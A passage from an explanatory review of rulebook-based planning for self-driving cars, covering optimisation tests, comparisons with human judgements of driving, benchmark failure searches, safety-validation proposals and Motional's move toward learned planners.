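which is lowest, at zero, when x = 0.5 and y = 0.25. The formula shows that any Lipschitz constant of at least 10.31 is valid, and the test used 11. It compared the algorithm with a uniform grid and with two versions of a standard method that always splits the most promising box. Each ran for 900 steps, with thresholds of 0 and 0.05.

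The usual version of the standard method still had a large gap, but a version whose bounds accounted for the threshold had the same gap as the new algorithm. The new algorithm's advantage was that it ruled out unsuitable policies faster, because it splits the widest undecided box and so spreads its effort. This helps when a lower-priority rule is used to choose among the remaining policies. But the better bounds simply reflect the fact that excess risk can't be negative, and both thresholds were attainable, so the correct lower bound was zero from the start. The test therefore shows little about the gaps when a threshold is out of reach, or about how the algorithm handles several rules.

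The second test simulates a car merging between two vehicles over five seconds. The car starts and ends at 15 meters per second. In the next lane, one vehicle starts 45 meters ahead of the car and the other 35 meters behind. Eight numbers determine the car's path. The simulation tests each candidate path against the same 200 samples of how the other drivers behave. On average, 10 percent of the rear drivers and 30 percent of the front drivers don't respond to the car. The risk measure is CVaR (conditional value at risk), which averages over the worst 5 percent of cases for collisions and the worst 10 percent for rear braking and headway. Comfort depends only on the car's own path.

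| Rule, highest first | Threshold | Excess at start | Excess at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with another vehicle | 0.015 m | 0 | 0 |
| Braking by the rear vehicle | 2.75 m/s² | 0.28 | 0 |
| Shortfall from a 3-second headway | 2.0 s | 0 | 0 |
| Discomfort | 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The starting path was a smooth curve that ignored the other vehicles. The algorithm took less than a millisecond to find a path that met the braking threshold. It reached its final path within 22 milliseconds, under the 50-millisecond limit, after about 370 risk evaluations.

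Those times exclude the evaluations, which could involve up to 370 × 200 = 74,000 simulated merges. The paper suggests that a neural network would usually replace the simulation in practice, but the certified gaps don't yet account for such a network's errors. The test therefore doesn't show that a car could do the whole calculation 20 times per second.

The excess on the collision rule can also be zero even though a simulated collision occurred. The worst 5 percent of 200 cases is ten cases. If one of them had an overlap of 15 centimeters and the other nine had none, the average would be 1.5 centimeters, exactly at the threshold. The sample is too small to reliably include rare dangers. An event with a probability of 0.001, like the pedestrian who steps out regardless, would be missing from 200 independent samples 82 percent of the time.

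The guarantees are weaker in this test than in the synthetic one because nobody knows the Lipschitz constants. Wongpiromsarn estimated them from the steepest changes between sampled pairs of paths and increased them by a safety factor. If the true risk changes faster than estimated somewhere between the samples, the algorithm can discard a region that contains the best path. Much larger constants would make this less likely, but the bounds would become so wide that the algorithm could rule out very little. The bounds are probably wide already, because halving all eight dimensions throughout the original box takes 255 splits, and 370 evaluations at two per split allow at most 185. The paper reports no certified gap for comfort, so the final score of 0.40 may be close to the best achievable or well above it.

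## Testing rulebooks against human judgement and using them to assess driving

A car can follow its rulebook exactly and still drive badly if the rules or their priorities are wrong. In 2021, Helou and colleagues ran the first direct test for such errors at Motional by comparing a rulebook's rankings with the judgments of experienced drivers.

The researchers simulated 92 traffic scenarios and sent a car through each in several ways, producing 576 realizations. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, 65 annotators watched pairs of videos of the same scenario and picked the one with more reasonable driving. All said they had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, and all had passed a test of easy comparisons. They made 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

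The scenarios covered a small part of driving. The weather was always sunny, there were no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and other road users never reacted to the car. The driving was much worse than normal because the researchers wanted difficult trade-offs. On average, the car broke four of the 14 rules in each realization, and followed all of them in only about 4 percent of realizations.

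### The rulebook against learned models

Experts at Motional wrote the rulebook without seeing the data. It gives the highest priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and leaves four pairs of rules incomparable, including the pair for clearance on the left and on the right.

To decide which realization in a pair was better, Helou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each realization a score that reflects all the votes for and against it. If one realization scores 3 and another scores 1, the model predicts that three-quarters of annotators will choose the first. The higher-scoring realization counts as the correct answer, and the accuracy of a model being tested is the share of pairs on which it picks that realization.

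The learned models took as input the difference between the two realizations' violation scores on each of the 14 rules. Logistic regression multiplies each difference by a weight and adds up the results, so it is in effect a scalar cost function with weights fitted to human preferences. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the differences, and a random forest takes a majority vote among many such trees. The researchers tested these models on scenarios left out of the training data. Because every model used the experts' rules, the study mainly compares ways of combining rules.

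The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because one realization was better on left clearance and the other on right clearance. On the remaining 1,564 pairs, its accuracy was 78.9 percent. For a comparison on all the pairs, the researchers used a small decision tree to rank the other 118.

| Model | Accuracy | Annotators who were more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 61% |
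| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 71% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 76% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 77% |

The rulebook was about four percentage points less accurate than the random forest and less than one point behind logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum. The reported margins are 2.4 to 3.5 points, so the gap between the rulebook and logistic regression is too small to show which is more accurate.

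The median annotator agreed with the correct answers 84.1 percent of the time, so people often disagreed with each other. But disagreement doesn't explain all of the rulebook's errors:

| Share of annotators on the majority side | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
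| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Over 90% | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

In the last row, where almost everyone agreed, the rulebook was still wrong on about 100 pairs, roughly a quarter of all its errors. Using the same violation scores, the random forest made half as many errors on those pairs, so much of the problem there must lie in how the rulebook combines the scores.

### What the rulebook explained and what it got wrong

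The rulebook is less accurate, but it gives a short reason for each choice. In one pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The rulebook ranks hitting the vehicle as better because avoiding people is its top rule, and 29 of 34 annotators agreed. Logistic regression and the random forest both chose hitting the pedestrian, and nothing in their training guaranteed that they would put people first.

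This failure barely shows in the accuracy figures, because accuracy counts every pair equally and only about 14 percent of the pairs involve a collision. A model that got all of those wrong and everything else right would score about 86 percent, higher than any model in the study.

The votes also pointed to specific faults in the rules:

- The required distance from pedestrians on the sidewalk was probably too large. The rulebook favored changing lanes to keep that distance, but all 14 annotators who judged the pair preferred the car that stayed in its lane.
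- The rule for pedestrians on the road gave too little weight to speed. It scored a slow pass as worse than a much faster one, and 33 of 34 annotators chose the slow one.
- The rulebook had no rules on comfort or on giving way to people at crosswalks.

Another case raises doubts about strict priority. One trajectory strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, while the other passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook places staying on the correct side above keeping clearance, so the close pass ranked higher. All 14 annotators chose the other trajectory. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of the higher-priority rule when it is below a threshold learned from data.

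### Fitting the priorities to the votes

In 2026, Chang and colleagues used the same votes to test the rulebook in their ScenicRules benchmark, a hierarchical rulebook that ranks groups of rules. They took its 19 rules from earlier work, including the Motional study, and wrote each as a short program that returns a violation score. They could not use the votes to test the four rules on progress and comfort. With the other 15, the rulebook was 80.9 percent accurate, and tuning the thresholds raised this to 81.8 percent.

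The base version used no training data, so a score between logistic regression and the random forest is a good result. But this test was less independent than the first, because the 2021 paper had already reported what the votes showed about several of the rules.

A technical detail that few people would think to question can change the explanation for a ranking without changing the ranking itself. By default, the benchmark uses the car's future path to decide whether another vehicle is in front, to the left or to the right. When Chang and colleagues used the direction the car was facing instead, only 23 of the 1,682 rankings changed, but the rule that decided the ranking changed in 251 pairs. In more than 200 cases, an engineer would therefore give a different reason for the same choice.

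They also wrote an algorithm that changes the order of the groups to fit people's preferences:

1. Start with the default order and count how many votes it matches.
2. Try swapping each pair of groups, and count again for each swap.
3. Keep the swap that improves the match most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no swap helps.

A cautious version swaps only neighboring groups, which keeps the result closer to the experts' order. Either version can miss the best order if reaching it takes two swaps, neither of which helps on its own.

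Chang and colleagues ran the algorithm separately for each of the 92 scenarios, with the safety-critical group fixed at the top. Accuracy rose from about 81 percent to 85.1 percent when only neighboring swaps were allowed, and to 86.0 percent with any swaps, which matched the best result from trying every order. They conclude that people's priorities depend on the context.

This result is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may be true. With one group fixed, the other four have only 4! = 24 possible orders, and each scenario has about 18 pairs on average. The algorithm never accepts a swap that lowers the match, so accuracy on the pairs used for fitting can't fall, even if the votes are random. The whole gain is about 84 pairs, or less than one per scenario. A convincing test would fit the order on some pairs and measure accuracy on others, but the paper describes no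 such split for this experiment.

### What agreement with annotators can establish

One of the fitted scenarios shows why votes alone can't identify the right priorities. When several pedestrians walk close to the car, the default rulebook favors a lane change to gain clearance, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. The algorithm therefore ranked predictability above clearance. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the pedestrians caused the violation, so the rule should distinguish between violations by the car and violations by others. Or the required clearance may have been too large, as Helou and colleagues concluded from a similar case. All three changes could fit these votes, but they would make a car behave differently elsewhere.

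The annotators were all drivers watching videos on a screen, and people who mostly walk or cycle might want more clearance. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened, so some annotators may have misunderstood what they saw. Even if they had perfect information, a majority preference wouldn't by itself make a good rule. If most drivers thought it reasonable to pass cyclists with 30 centimeters to spare, the right response would be to keep the clearance rule.

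Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining 20 percent disagreement to variation in human judgment, citing the median annotator's 84 percent agreement with the pooled answer. A model could score higher than that, up to 100 percent if it always gave the pooled answer. Some disagreements are worth investigating, because the earlier rulebook made errors on pairs where annotators were nearly unanimous.

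Votes seem most useful for finding faults in metrics, thresholds and lower-ranked rules. When 14 out of 14 people reject a rulebook's choice, something is probably wrong with the rulebook or with what they could see. Votes are a much weaker basis for deciding whether pedestrians should come before passengers, because few pairs test such priorities and the people most affected may not have voted.

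### Searching for failures in driving agents

Since a rulebook applies only to outcomes, ScenicRules can use one to test any driving agent. Chang and colleagues write its scenarios in Scenic, a programming language in which a quantity such as another car's speed can be a range, so one program covers many versions of a situation.

For ordinary traffic, the researchers represented each scenario as a list of the car's maneuver and the position and maneuver of every other road user. The distance between two scenarios is the number of entries that differ. Starting from a small set, they repeatedly added the scenario farthest from all those already chosen. They chose 100 of the 1,616 possible scenarios with two other vehicles, and 100 of the 3,232 that also have a pedestrian. Every scenario they left out differs from at least one chosen scenario in at most two entries. This coverage is looser than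 it sounds, because those two entries can be another vehicle's position and maneuver.

Another 27 scenarios come from collision reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles publishes. A language model turned summaries of the reports into Scenic programs, and people corrected its mistakes.

The tests covered two agents in a simulator, a simple rule-based planner that steers along a given path and an agent trained to drive by reinforcement learning. For each scenario, a search program ran 30 versions and used the results to look for ones where the agent did worse.

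Each violated rule adds 2ᵐ to a run's error value, where m is the number of rules that rank below it. If four rules have weights of 8, 4, 1 and 1, a run that breaks the first and last gets 9 out of a possible 14, or 0.64. As in the reward of Veer and colleagues, each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined.

| Scenarios | Agent | Runs that broke a rule | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | Rule-based | 76.6% | 0.127 |
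| | Learned | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | Rule-based | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| | Learned | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| | Learned | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Rule-based | 98.0% | 0.265 |
| | Learned | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The learned agent did worse than the rule-based planner in ordinary traffic but better in near-accidents. In near-accidents among vehicles, the planner's average error was almost twice the agent's, perhaps because the planner kept following its path when it needed to swerve. A single score for all scenarios would have hidden this difference.

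The same scenario could also produce different failures. When an oncoming vehicle turned left across the car's path, the car hit it in one version and swerved off the road in another. Across the two sets of ordinary scenarios, the search found between 168 and 350 distinct combinations of broken rules for each agent.

The search looked for failures and counted a run if it broke even one minor rule, so these percentages are not failure rates for normal driving. The error value also doesn't reflect how severe each violation is. Both agents are basic, so the results are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis.

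### Rulebooks in safety validation

Collin and colleagues connected rulebooks to the car industry's safety process. ISO/PAS 21448, a 2019 guidance document, covers hazards caused by an inadequate design rather than a malfunction. Its process starts with a description of what the car is supposed to do. Engineers can't list the right action for every traffic situation, and a fully learned system contains no explicit description. Collin and colleagues propose using a rulebook as this description, since the same priorities apply in any scenario.

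An example with three rules illustrates this. Keeping clear of objects ranks first, staying in the lane second, and reaching the goal in zero time third. No car can satisfy the third rule, but it ranks faster trips above slower ones without anyone having to work out the shortest possible time for each scenario. A parked car blocks part of the lane, and the approaching car can stop behind it, drive straight past too closely, or move left to leave enough room.

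| Lane | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Wide enough to pass | Move left, stop, drive straight |
| Too narrow | Stop, move left, drive straight |

In the narrow lane, the best trajectory is for the car to wait forever. If the developers don't want that, they have found a fault in the specification before building a planner. Collin and colleagues suggest requiring less clearance at low speed, so the car can creep past.

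They also suggest that a trajectory might pass a test if it doesn't violate either of the top two rules. By that standard, a car that stops behind the parked vehicle passes even when the lane is wide and the car has no reason to wait. Comparing the trajectory with better alternatives, as in the pass-or-fail test of *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, would detect the unnecessary stop.

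The paper proposes using rule violations as an early warning of problems in situations that nobody anticipated. If a car often passes too close to objects, its violations will reveal the problem long before it crashes or a safety driver has to take over. Engineers can then look for the cause, such as poor localization, and test more situations of that kind. This only works if violations predict crashes, which the paper argues but does not support with data. A completed drive can also score well by luck. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to stay well away from it, its violation score for clearance is still zero.

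Collin and colleagues acknowledge that a rulebook is not enough to demonstrate safety, and that agreeing on the rules takes a lot of time. Their analysis also assumes that the car has perfect information about its surroundings. But the idea has some official support. They report that Singapore's Technical Reference 68, a 2019 standards document on self-driving cars, recommends a hierarchy of rules for when traffic laws conflict.

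### Measuring human drivers

Anyone who scores a self-driving car against traffic rules needs to know how well people follow them. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules*, measured this in a large dataset that Waymo recorded in six American cities. They chose the topic partly because Collin and colleagues leave the user to decide how much violation is acceptable.

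The scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance. The following-distance score is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the distance the driver would cover in three seconds. A driver who should leave 9 meters and leaves 8.5 scores 0.94. The speed score is the speed limit divided by the driver's speed, capped at 1.

| Rule | Average score | Drivers who fully complied |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | 0.867 | Over 50% |
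| Speed limit | 0.967 | Over 60% |

The distance score overstates how well drivers keep their distance, because those with nobody close ahead score 1. The speed figures exclude vehicles traveling below 80 percent of the limit, to leave out parked cars and traffic jams. Some very low distance scores come from recording errors that make vehicles appear to overlap.

Bogdoll and colleagues found almost no speed scores below 0.75. A score of 0.75 means driving at 1/0.75 = 1.33 times the limit, which is 67 km/h on a road with a limit of 50 km/h. So drivers usually stayed within about 33 percent of the limit, not 25 percent as the paper concludes.

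The study scores each rule separately and doesn't rank the rules, so it can't show which rule drivers break when two conflict. Its figures can still help a designer see the practical effect of a threshold. For example, nearly half of these drivers would violate a strict three-second rule. That might be a reason to relax the threshold, or it might mean that people drive too close together, and the measurements alone don't show which.

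### How Motional's cars plan now

NuTonomy's cars used rulebooks in 2019, according to Censi and colleagues, and Aptiv called them a critical element of its approach. Motional's more recent accounts describe a different kind of planner.

In *Technical Speaking*, a post on Motional's website, Hu (2025) announced the company's move from rule-based planning to machine learning. One reason was that rules "conflict and interact in unforeseen ways" as a system grows, which makes the system hard to debug. In the new planner, a neural network and an optimization program propose trajectories, and a learned model ranks them. The model's training balances safety, comfort and similarity to human driving. The company also uses reinforcement learning with rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Hu doesn't mention rulebooks, so it's unclear from the post whether the old planner used them.

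In July 2025, Major, the company's chief executive, argued that purely end-to-end systems give engineers too little insight to make them safe enough. By January 2026, the company's stated plans had moved closer to such systems. CleanTechnica's *How Motional's Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible Reality* (2026) describes a transition toward a "single learned decision process" that covers perception, decisions and control.

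Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA)* (2026) says that the company has developed "safety principles" for driving behavior, applies pass-or-fail criteria to simulated drives, and draws on standards including ISO 21448. Any of these could include a rulebook, but the sections on planning and testing don't name one. Motional has also announced the Concept-Wrapper Network, a separate method that its researchers developed with MIT to explain what a learned planner does.

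These public statements don't show whether Motional still uses rulebooks. A learned planner is compatible with them, since Collin and colleagues explicitly allowed for one as long as its trajectories score well. The company could be using a rulebook to design rewards or judge test drives without mentioning it. It could equally have replaced rulebooks with a weighted combination of safety, comfort and human-likeness, which is closer to what Hu describes.
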